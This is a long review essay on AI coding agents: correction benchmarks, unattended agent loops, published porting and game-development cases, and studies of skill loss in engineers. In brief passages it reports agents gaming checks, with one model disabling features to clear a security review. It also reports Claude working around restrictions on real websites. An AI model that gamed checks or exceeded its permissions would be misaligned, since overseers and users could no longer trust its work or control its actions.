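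*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much correction the same simulated user gives different agents. Its 109 tasks are rebuilt from 11,260 recorded sessions, many of them from SWE-chat. The simulated user speaks only when the agent does something like what prompted the original user to speak. The imitation is fairly convincing. Four people who compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to chance.

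Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the seven models, passed 63% of the tasks and received an average of 1.38 corrections per task, counting each mild hint as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7, the weakest, passed 40% and received 2.17 corrections per task. Across all seven, models with higher pass rates tended to receive fewer corrections (correlation −0.92).

Better agents need less steering, but the strongest model still drew more than one correction per task, only about a third fewer than the weakest. The correlation doesn't show that corrections helped, because users have more to correct when an agent is failing. Wu and colleagues also kept only sessions with clear goals and checkable outcomes, under 1% of the total. This largely excludes work where developers are still figuring out what they want, which probably needs the most steering.

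Newer benchmarks cover some of what these leave out. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), the simulated user edits the code while the agent is working, in a way that conflicts with the task. *SWE-Journey* (2026) builds longer jobs around four kinds of user drawn from real interactions. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) separates meeting the stated objective from being accepted by users with different expertise, so it comes closest to measuring errors of aim.

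### What steering demonstrably contributes

Steering most clearly helps by giving the agent information it lacks. Developers interrupt mainly to supply context, and they add more of their own knowledge once they have seen a first attempt. In SWE-INTERACT, agents started with most of the goals but rarely passed without nearly all of them. Approving individual commands helps much less, at least after the first few dozen requests.

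How much a person's corrections contribute is unknown, because none of these studies gave the same agent the same tasks with and without a person who could correct it midway. The 83% and 38% in Kumar and colleagues' study come closest to that comparison, but they describe a small group of developers, mostly new to agents, who used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. The Stanford trial won't settle the question, because its task descriptions contain everything needed to pass.

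When an engineer can describe a task completely, there is little evidence that watching a current agent improves the result, so she could reasonably leave the agent alone until review. Watching makes the most sense when she expects to learn something from the first version, but even then she may not need to do it. The engineer with the export button could also have found the phone numbers at the end, though the agent would then have had to redo whatever it had built on the mistake.

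## What happened when agents ran unattended

Many engineers now run too many agents to watch them all. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents simultaneously at least once a week. Some engineers write software that restarts an agent until a job is finished. Several have published the results and costs, and OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish a job without help.

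### How an unattended loop works

An agent's own loop ends when the model judges the task done. Armin Ronacher's *The Coming Loop* (2026) describes a second loop around the first. An agent takes a task from a queue, works on it and stops. The harness, an ordinary program that runs the agent, then tests whether the task is really finished. If it isn't, the harness continues the session, starts a fresh one or passes the task to another machine.

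Programmers often call this a Ralph loop, after a character in *The Simpsons*. Lazzaro (2026), in *Inside One Engineer's Journey to Master Long-Running Agents*, gives the version he uses as an engineer at the delivery company DoorDash:

1. The harness starts an agent with the objective and a progress file, which lists what earlier sessions finished and what remains.
2. The agent works, updates the file and ends with a signal for either "success" or "retry".
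3. After "retry", the harness starts a new session with the updated file.
4. After "success", it starts a second agent, which compares the code with the plan and looks for missed requirements.
5. If the second agent asks for changes, its comments go into the next session. If it approves, the loop ends.

The harness also stops after a set number of rounds. Lazzaro uses fresh sessions because a model can take in only so much text at once, and an agent may lose track of a long plan when most of the way through it. He uses a separate reviewer because an agent that has spent half an hour on a feature still holds the assumptions it made. OpenAI built a simpler loop into Codex in April 2026. According to Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog collects accounts of work with agents, the user sets a goal and Codex keeps working until it judges that the goal is met or its budget runs out.

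How much a loop improves the result depends on the check. Suppose an agent gets a job right in a share p of its attempts, the check accepts all correct work, and it also accepts a share f of faulty work. If each attempt is independent of the last and the loop runs until the check accepts something, then

share of accepted results that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

When half of all attempts are correct (p = 0.5), a check that lets through one faulty attempt in ten gives results that are right 91% of the time. A check that lets through half of the faulty attempts gives 67%, and one that lets them all through gives 50%, the same as without the loop. Errors of aim tend to fall into this last case, because the tests are based on the agent's misreading and a new attempt will probably repeat it.

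Limiting the number of rounds saves money and also lowers the risk of accepting faulty work. If the agent cannot do the job, every result the check accepts is wrong. If the check accepts one in ten faulty results, there is a 65% chance that it will accept one within ten rounds.

### How often OpenAI's agents finished alone

According to OpenAI's November report, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. From 1 August to 18 October, they completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code. These rates depend on how OpenAI judged success and which tasks researchers gave the agents.

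For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how each task had ended, and excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. It updated the method for the comparison between March and October. A classifier can mistake a plausible result for a correct one, and a task that somebody quietly gave up on may leave no evidence of how it ended. Both would make the success rate look too high.

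OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they have learned which ones agents do well, the rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. But people also tend to hand over harder work as they trust the tools more, and the September report found that higher-level and longer tasks were becoming more common. Grouping tasks by the time a person would need makes them roughly comparable in length, but not in difficulty.

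An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can still save time. Suppose a job would take an engineer three hours by hand. She spends half an hour describing it to an agent and checking the result, and if the agent has failed, she does the job herself. On average she spends 127 minutes instead of 180. With a 79% success rate she would spend 68 minutes, and with 25% she would spend 165, saving only 15. Below about 17% she would lose time. These figures assume that she recognises every failure and can salvage nothing from it.

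OpenAI's report doesn't establish why the two kinds of work differ so much. One plausible reason is that a monitoring agent produces an alert or a diagnosis that somebody reads once, while serving code stays in use and has to work with everything around it. Other evidence from OpenAI also suggests that agents are good at diagnosing problems. Several teams there held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

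Agents at OpenAI now do far more work than anyone could supervise closely. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October they ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In interviews for the report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine output. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

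### Jobs that already have an answer

The largest published successes mostly involve copying or speeding up a program that already works. One example is Bun, the program that runs JavaScript code for Claude Code. In an account quoted by Willison, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, says he wanted to move it from Zig to Rust because many of its bugs came from mistakes in handling memory, and Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Agents did the port in 11 days, adding over a million lines of code. It would have cost around $165,000 at list prices, but Sumner works for Anthropic and didn't have to pay.

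Nobody could review a million lines in the usual way, but Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same million checks could run against both the old and new versions. Agents also reviewed each other's work. Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. It starts 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner says that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

The port was only partly unattended. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the loops' output for signs of trouble, and when he found some, he had Claude change the loop that wrote the code instead of correcting the code himself.

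A smaller port gives a similar picture. The company Reco rebuilt JSONata, a language for querying data, in the programming language Go. Willison reports that the first working version took seven hours and $400, again with the help of an existing set of tests. Reco then ran the old and new versions side by side for a week to confirm that they gave the same answers. That week was a useful addition, because real use covers cases that nobody thought to test. (Reco's headline claimed a saving of $500,000 a year, which Willison calls a bit hyperbolic.)

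In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, had an agent look for ways to speed up Liquid, the company's 20-year-old system for filling in web page templates. After about 120 automated experiments over two days, the benchmark ran 53% faster and used 61% fewer memory allocations. A script ran 974 tests and the benchmark after each change, so the agent could tell if it had made Liquid faster and if it had broken anything.

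Amazon has used agents to build an emulator, a program that imitates its cloud services on a developer's own computer. The agents made 29,684 commits in the first three weeks, or over 1,400 a day. No team could read that much code, so Amazon presumably checked much of it against the real services, which the emulator has to match.

An agent porting an existing program can copy its behaviour instead of guessing at most of what the new version should do. What each command in Bun should do was already settled, and the port is right if it does the same. If an old version of the application already had the export button and hid phone numbers from junior staff, an agent that matched its behaviour would hide them too, without knowing why. It would also copy any mistakes.

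### Building something new

In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, Lalit Maganti describes using agents to build better tools for the database system SQLite in about 250 hours of evenings, weekends and holidays. For the first month he acted as a "semi-technical manager" and left almost all the design and all the code to Claude. He was still giving instructions, so the agents weren't running unattended, but he wasn't following the code. By late January he had a working parser, a formatter and a website to try them on. He then read the code in detail, found it to be "complete spaghetti", and threw it away.

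In the second version, Maganti made many more of the decisions himself. After each large batch of generated code, he stopped to consider whether it was ugly and had it restructured, sometimes in ways the AI couldn't identify.

Design gave Maganti the most trouble. In passages that Willison quotes, he describes spending weeks following the AI through designs that felt productive and then "collapsed under scrutiny", and he wonders whether he would have been faster thinking alone. He explains that code has a right answer, at least locally, because it compiles and passes its tests, while a design doesn't. He also kept putting off important decisions because restructuring took little effort, and the code stayed confusing in the meantime.

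Still, he says agents are the main reason the tools exist. The discarded prototype gave him something concrete to criticise, which got him past years of reluctance to start. Letting agents run unattended for a month can help someone start a project in this way, if they are willing to throw the result away.

*Ralph Wiggum Loops* describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Three agents worked through a game's issue list for about nine hours and completed 71 issues, or one for every 23 minutes of agent time. The run cost little, using 17% of the week's allowance on a Claude subscription and adding about $12 in charges for automated tests.

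The worse problem was that features stopped working. Players could type "1337h4xx0r" to unlock a developer mode, and they also typed numbers to choose from menus. One agent, repairing the menus, used a function that reads the digits at the start of text. The function turned the code into 1337, which the game treated as a menu choice. The tests still passed because none covered this case. The feature broke three times, because each agent saw only its own issue and each repair moved the bug somewhere else. Two agents also wrote the same helper function in different files, and others stored the same information in two places. The developer calls the result a "game-shaped pile of features", but would do it again with better safeguards, such as tests that play through the game from start to finish.

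Lazzaro had a similar experience when he asked a team of agents to build different parts of a feature at once. The instructions left gaps, and each agent filled them in its own way, so the parts didn't fit together. Telling one agent that it was "the best Go developer who ever lived" made no difference. He discarded whole pull requests that had taken hours.

Lazzaro did better when he moved his own involvement to the start. Now an agent studies the existing code, asks him what he wants and writes a plan. After he reviews the plan, the loop works for hours while he sleeps or sits in meetings. He began to get usable features of a few thousand lines, though not every time. He warns that if an engineer doesn't know the code well enough to answer the agent's questions, the agent will make wrong assumptions.

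He also ran his system unattended, giving it one sentence from an Anthropic article that asked for a program for making retro games, with editors for levels and characters. It ran for 12 hours and cost $250, and he published the result unchanged. This shows that a loop can now build something substantial from a very short request. But the request left almost every decision open, so very few results could have been wrong, whereas a feature for DoorDash's customers has to do what they need.

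### Why lasting code is harder

Ronacher, a well-known open-source programmer, gladly uses loops for porting code (he moved one of his own libraries to Go this way), searching for faster code, security scans and research. He points out that in most of these cases the agent either transforms existing code or produces something nobody intends to keep. He thinks this matters more than having an exact measure of success, since a second model's opinion is often enough to keep a loop going.

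He has had little success with code he cares about. He complains that agents respond to each failure with a local defence. Suppose every order in the shop application should have a delivery date, and some don't. An agent fixing the export adds a rule for missing dates, another adds one to the invoices, and a third adds one to the orders page. Each repair passes its tests, so the loop accepts it. A better repair would stop the application from saving an order without a date, making all three rules unnecessary. Repeated over many rounds, he says, local defences make a system look more robust while it becomes harder to understand. He believes the problem has got worse because agents now work for 30 minutes or more without interruption, and he prefers the code he got the previous autumn, when he steered the agents more.

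This is one programmer's taste, but it fits the rise in complexity that He and colleagues measured in projects using Cursor. A reviewing agent may not help much with that complexity either. Anthropic uses such reviews extensively but found they could be "myopic", and its engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering software to guard against hypothetical problems.

The developer James Shore, whom Willison quotes, explains why this matters more for code that lasts. If a team produces twice as much code at the same maintenance cost per piece, its maintenance bill doubles. If the cost per piece also doubles, the bill quadruples. To keep the bill level, the team would have to halve the cost per piece. This doesn't apply to prototypes and experiments, because people delete them. Soohoon Choi, whom Willison also quotes, expects competition to push AI companies towards models that write simple,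 maintainable code because it is cheaper for everyone. Ronacher sees little sign of this so far.

Other experienced programmers disagree with him about the present. Nakazawa says in *Modern Engineering Values* that agents now write code as good as his own or better. He ran Codex in a loop on Athena Crisis, a game he had written by hand, and it fixed 70 bugs and added features while he worked on other projects. This is lasting code, and Codex had no finished version to copy.

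Nakazawa's case differs from Ronacher's in several ways. Fixing a bug is a fairly well-defined job, and he usually makes the agent write a test that fails because of the bug before it attempts a repair. He knew the code because he had written it, and it already had a structure for the agents to follow. Although the loop ran without him, he kept the final judgement. He also reviews what the agents produce, though he doesn't study every less critical change closely.

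### A company that ships every hour

These cases suggest that unattended work goes well when a check can test whether the goal was met, when an existing program shows what the result should do, or when nobody needs to keep the output. Spawn, an online game whose players change the world by typing requests to an AI character called Savi, meets none of these conditions. Its code is new and has to keep working, and no set of tests could determine whether a game is fun. Yet according to Willison's summary of an account by its developer, Jacob Sansbury, agents develop the game on their own, change the live code directly and release a new version every hour.

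The team judges changes by what happens to players. About 60% of the work starts from an error in the running game, something odd in the logs, a feature request or a bug report. Savi writes many of the bug reports herself. An agent decides whether a report describes a real fault, and the player often gets a fix within the hour. The team can undo a broken change in 30 seconds, and it breaks things on purpose to test that recovery works. It treats an hour without a release as its most serious kind of incident.

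Spawn therefore suggests another condition, that mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Its users look at the work all the time, and a mistake lasts minutes. The method wouldn't suit every product, and Willison has trouble imagining it for software where failures do more harm. For example, rolling back the software doesn't help once somebody has downloaded a file of phone numbers.

The arrangement is also expensive and depends heavily on one supplier. Spawn spends over $3 million a month on AI, about 30 times its payroll. Sansbury says that Claude Fable 5 was the first model to make this way of working possible, and that the cheaper Opus 5.5 isn't quite good enough. Ronacher worries about what happens to code that only agents understand if trade restrictions remove the best models. The US directive that cut off Fable 5 in June lasted 19 days, long enough for more than 450 releases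 at Spawn's pace.

Spawn also broke when the team gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a list of faults from a security review. Astra secured the insecure parts by switching them off, which stopped every feature in the game from working. The change would have passed a check that looked only for security holes. Agents can also go beyond what people allow them to do. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

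A good check can determine when the loop should stop, but an agent that can't do the work will still fail repeatedly. Model-serving code seems to meet the conditions fairly well, since engineers can test whether a faster version still gives the same answers, yet OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of such jobs alone.

### What the published cases leave out

People write about projects that turned out well or taught them something. Suppose 100 teams try a large port and 10 succeed. If half of the successful teams publish an account and one in 30 of the others does, readers will see five successes and three failures and conclude that most ports work. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the published cases show what agents can do but not how often they succeed. Average results are much less striking. In Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data, unattended agents added less than a third as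 many commits as interactive ones.

The published failures may be unusually mild as well. Maganti did release his tools, and Lazzaro describes his early mistakes in an article that introduces the system he built to avoid them. Somebody who abandoned a project after a month of running an agent in a loop has less reason to write about it. Several writers also have something to gain from a good result. Sumner's employer sells the model that did his port, and Sansbury is describing his own company's product.

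None of these projects had a comparison group. Without agents, Sumner would probably have kept fixing bugs in the Zig version, since programmers have long considered it a mistake to rewrite a large program from scratch. The port may be very valuable, but it makes little sense to ask how many months the agents saved him.

Most accounts are also published too soon to show whether the code is easy to maintain. Maganti's January prototype seemed fine until he read the code, and the Rust version of Bun had been in use for about three weeks when Sumner published his account. A public record of later corrections would help. OpenAI keeps one for the mathematical results it released on 6 October, and The Rundown AI reports that by the next day it listed three manuscripts withdrawn because of a sign error and 14 others revised. A similar record for agent-written software would have to cover years,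 because a badly designed system can pass its tests for a long time before anyone needs to change it.

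## Whether delegation weakens an engineer's own judgement

Checking an agent's work helps only if the engineer can recognise a mistake. Bainbridge warned that people lose this ability when they stop doing the work themselves. Applied to software, the warning contains three claims. An engineer who delegates may understand her own project less and be unable to say, for example, which customer details an export button reads. She may lose skill in general and struggle to debug any program without help. Or she may become worse at judging which work is worth doing, such as whether shop owners need an export button at all. Researchers have run experiments on understanding and skill, but the evidence about choosing worthwhile work is almost all indirect.

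### Understanding the code

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its software. Teams have always had some of this debt, because no single person needs to understand a whole system. The paper argues that AI makes it build up faster and harder to detect, since a developer can accept code without learning how it works.

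Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the loss of comprehension for code that people had just produced. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chatbot. For a third method, they read only the description. The experimenter then planted small faults in all three methods, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants, without prior warning, to find them.

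| Code | Planted faults found | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot cut the average time to write a method from about 25 minutes to under 15. Searching the method took 30 seconds longer, so a developer would have to return to it about 20 times to lose the time saved. But people also missed 20% of the faults in the chatbot's code, compared with 11.5% in their own, and a missed fault can waste far more than a few minutes. They knew the chatbot's code less well but didn't test it noticeably more. One participant described the attitude as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

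If we used these shares as d, the chance that a check-in catches an error, the best interval between check-ins would be about a fifth shorter for unfamiliar code than for code the engineer wrote by hand. That difference is modest, but the planted faults were errors of execution, participants had an exact description of what the code should do, and the tasks were tiny. Several participants expected the gap to grow with program size.

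In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files, and half had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about the code they had just submitted.

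The students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better because they started from a more complete game. After adjusting for how good the first version was, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse. That adjustment isn't entirely fair to the agent users, because a student who reached the same result without an agent is probably the stronger programmer. The analysis also adjusts for scores on a 12-question web programming quiz, but this can correct for only part of the difference.

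The loss of understanding is therefore fairly well established, at least for short tasks and over a few hours. How much it matters depends on whether the engineer ever has to work without the agent or catch an error it can't detect. An engineer who knows only that the export button's tests passed has no reason to wonder about phone numbers, but might well do so if they knew that the code copies every column of the order table.

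### Learning and losing skill

An engineer who doesn't understand one file can read it, but a missing skill affects everything she works on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, with or without an AI assistant. Most were freelance or professional developers, and none had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. The assistant was a chatbot that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and debugging.

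The AI group averaged about half marks on the quiz, and the group without AI about two-thirds. (The gap was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15%, although the paper gives it as 17%.) If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would beat a random AI user about 70% of the time. The gap was widest on debugging questions. While working, people without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for AI users. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught the group without AI how the library works.

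The AI users learned less and gained little time in return. They finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true saving may be slightly larger, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished.

The AI users differed a lot among themselves. Shen and Tamkin watched their screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 into six groups.

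| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
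| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as people who had no AI. This does not show that AI is harmless to those who use it thoughtfully, because people chose their own approach and the groups are tiny. Those who kept asking the assistant to repair their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, as one would expect of people who were struggling anyway. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, makes no causal claim about the six patterns in its summary.

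Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which require even less participation than a chatbot. Their trial shows that people learned less of something new within an hour, but it doesn't show that experienced engineers forget what they already know. Scientific American reports that relying on AI degrades the abilities of software engineers as well as physicians, but for engineers, a trial like this one supports only the narrower finding that people learn less.

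#### Giving up sooner

People might also become less willing to struggle with a problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, using fractions and reading comprehension instead of code. Some participants had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers removed it without warning after about ten minutes, and everyone then had three more problems to solve unaided. Skipping a problem carried no penalty, so the researchers counted it as giving up.

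In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who hadn't solved 74%. This gap probably overstated the harm, because the experiment excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, and in the AI group such people could stay in by copying answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before the AI was available. Former AI users then solved 71% of the problems and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, former AI users solved 76% of the problems and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

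Most of the harm in the second experiment occurred among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The 37 people who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%, well above the group that never had it. Access to an AI they didn't use can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had scored similarly on the earlier test. Differences in ability or motivation may also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

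These experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, paid people the same whatever they answered, and measured the effect immediately. An engineer whose customers are waiting has more reason to persist than the participants did. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller comparison using logic puzzles. People who had chosen to ask for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

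*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025 and identified a style of practice that it links to AI. Users who practised more in that style improved more slowly, unless they were on the rosters of elite contests that forbid AI. The study suggests that qualifying for such contests selects people who use AI to add to their practice rather than to avoid it. Knowing that they will have to perform without AI may also change how people use it, but the data are observational and can't establish either explanation.

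### What developers did in real projects

If delegation made engineers careless, their daily work might show it. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined code editor records from 800 developers, half of whom used JetBrains' AI assistant. The records cover October 2022 to October 2024, before agents were common.

| Average change per month | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
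| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Switches back to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

AI users weren't practising less, if typing and debugging count as practice. But some of the difference could come from how the researchers chose the two groups. An AI user had to have used the assistant in every month from April to October 2024, while a non-user needed only some activity at the start and end of the two years. A developer who was gradually leaving programming could easily qualify as a non-user but was unlikely to qualify as an AI user. Some non-users may also have been pasting code from ChatGPT.

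The developers don't seem to notice these changes. In a separate survey of 62 professionals who used AI, 82% said it had made them more productive, and about half said it hadn't changed how often they edited code or switched context. The records give more reason to be cautious about self-reports than evidence about skill. Developers probably type much less now than when the records were collected, because agents write nearly all the code in many sessions.

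In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) looked for signs of complacency by comparing 669 developers in 103 GitHub repositories on 11 measures before and after agents arrived. Coding effort stayed the same, all three testing measures improved modestly, and pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Reviews, however, became faster, less detailed and more permissive.

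Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in much the same way as the first group's. Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the second group's change from the first's, therefore attributes almost none of the change to agents. If the first group were compared only with its own past, the whole change would appear to come from agents and to match what Bainbridge and Endsley predicted.

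This comparison rules out an effect that appears only where agents are at work, but not an effect of AI in general. A repository without agent activity can still have many developers who use autocomplete, ask a chatbot about unfamiliar code or run an agent privately on their own computers. If these habits make reviewers more trusting, they affect both groups, and the subtraction removes that effect. Reviewers may also have become quicker for reasons unrelated to AI, such as heavier workloads. Separating these explanations would require either a comparison group that uses no AI, which is hard to find now that so many developers refuse to work without it, or a comparison between projects that adopted AI to very different degrees.

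Awan's encouraging results also call for caution. AI tools write long descriptions and many tests with little prompting, so some of the added text and testing may come from the tools and not from more conscientious developers. Developers can also keep up their effort without keeping up their skill, because they can spend as many hours on code as before while making fewer of the difficult decisions.

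### The sense of which work is worth doing

No published study appears to have measured whether engineers who delegate more become worse at choosing what to work on. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls for long-term studies of whether heavy delegation erodes expertise, but only the expertise needed to review agents' work and recover from their failures. Skill at choosing work is harder to test than skill at debugging, because nobody learns what an unbuilt feature would have been worth, and the value of a built one can take months to become clear.

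Evidence that engineers now do more low-value work doesn't show whether delegation weakens their judgement either. If an agent cuts the time needed to build the export button from three hours to ten minutes, building it for a handful of shops may become sensible. More such work would therefore be consistent with either good or bad judgement. To distinguish between the two, a researcher would have to know what the engineer expected the work to be worth and what it turned out to be worth.

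#### The case that judgement comes from doing

The programmer Addy Osmani says that nearly all his taste and judgement came from writing routine code, fixing bugs and solving problems thousands of times. In *Earning taste and judgment*, he argues that agents now take over that repetitive work, so junior engineers will have to seek out the same learning on purpose.

Doing the work could teach judgement in at least two ways. First, engineers learn how much effort a job takes, which helps them decide whether it is worth doing. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of. An engineer who doesn't know how hard a job is will also find it difficult to tell whether an agent's solution is needlessly complicated. Second, slow work leaves time for doubt. An engineer who writes the export by hand has to type "phone" in the list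 of columns, and may stop to ask who will open the file. If building the button takes an afternoon, she has a reason to call a shop owner first. When it takes one sentence to an agent, the call is more effort than the feature.

#### The case that delegation improves judgement

Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026), in *More Than Productivity?*, followed 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks around the launch of GitHub's unattended agent in May 2025. Developers who delegated to it did more exploratory work and no less work refining existing software, and they moved into roles that call for more initiative and oversight. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents relieve people of routine work and turn them from implementers into decision-makers.

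Developers describe the same shift in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), where 12.4% of responses about what AI had made possible concerned new work such as directing agents, deciding when their work is finished and building the tools they need. Engineers who make more decisions get more practice at it, and one who can try five versions of the orders page in the week she used to spend on one also sees five sets of reactions from shop owners. Knowing what is worth building may also depend less on writing code than programmers assume. In Anthropic's Claude Code sessions, people from other occupations reached verified success nearly as often as software workers did.

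Tang and colleagues' results show that developers take on more of this higher-level work, but not that they do it well. Giving an agent a task and reviewing its pull request may count as a more senior role, regardless of how good the decision behind it is. Developers also chose whether to delegate, and those moving into broader roles had more reason to.

Both positions accept that people need to see the results of their decisions, but they disagree about whether people must also build the software themselves. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise don't require it, so an engineer who delegates the code and visits the shops could learn more about what is worth building than one who writes every line and never hears from a customer. That seems right for an engineer who already knows how software fits together, but it is more doubtful for a beginner, who may not recognise the cues until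 she has built something herself. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), developers wanted AI to take over tedious work and leave the final decisions to them.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The strongest evidence on remedies comes from outside software. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Restricting how the tutor helped partly reduced the harm, according to Liu and colleagues. The restricted version ran on the same model, so any company that offers an AI tool could make a similar change.

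In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. The equivalent for an engineer would be to write the code or the plan herself and have the agent criticise it. Designing software is different enough from talking to people that the size of the benefit may not carry over.

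Warning people about a later test has also helped. In experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, people who relied on an external aid did worse on a surprise memory test, but the harm almost vanished when they knew about the test in advance. A team could try this by telling engineers that they will have to explain merged code to a colleague without notes. But Shen and Tamkin's participants knew that a quiz was coming, and those with AI still scored lower. The participants had also been told to finish as fast as possible, which is closer to working conditions than a memory experiment is.

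The evidence is weaker for coding agents. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, the seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming at the start, and even they did worse than the average student who had only the chatbot. Users who turned the requirements into technical instructions understood their code better than those who pasted the requirements in (74% against 65%), and the two groups had similar backgrounds. Users chose these habits themselves, so a randomised trial might find a smaller benefit.

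Some developers protect their skills by not using AI for some work. Seven of the 33 people Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they avoid it when learning something new or working on hobby projects. This resembles Bainbridge's advice that plant operators take manual control for part of each shift. Anthropic and OpenAI offer learning modes that explain more and do less of the work, but Liu and colleagues consider it an open question whether an assistant that teaches by asking questions can avoid the loss of persistence.

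### A trial of judgement

To test whether delegation weakens engineers' sense of what is worth doing, a trial could vary feedback and building by hand separately. Asking half the participants to give up AI would drive away the heaviest users, as METR found. A group of companies could instead let everyone keep their agents and randomly choose, independently, which engineers spend one day a week building features by hand and which get a monthly report on how customers used the features they approved. Comparing the four resulting groups would show whether building by hand matters once people have good feedback, and whether feedback is enough without it.

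The outcome measure would be a test of how well engineers choose what to build. Every three months, each engineer would rank 20 proposed features that another team had already built and tried on a random half of its customers. She would not know the results, and her score would be how closely her ranking matched the measured benefits. A few proposals should appear in every round to show whether her standards had shifted. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar check. In each survey, people rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea that stayed the same. The tests would need supervision, because in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies 25% to 35% of people in the group without AI used it anyway.

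If the test included only features that a company had chosen to build, it would miss good ideas that people reject. With agents, companies could also build a random sample of rejected proposals and try them on customers, which used to be too expensive.

With about 350 engineers, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those who did and didn't build by hand. That is less than half the gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz. Each random assignment splits the whole group in two, so the same engineers could also test the effect of feedback. Detecting whether one remedy works only alongside the other would take far more engineers. The trial would have to run for at least a year, and engineers who have written code by hand for 20 years might not change measurably even then. It would therefore need enough engineers in their first few years of work to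 analyse them separately.
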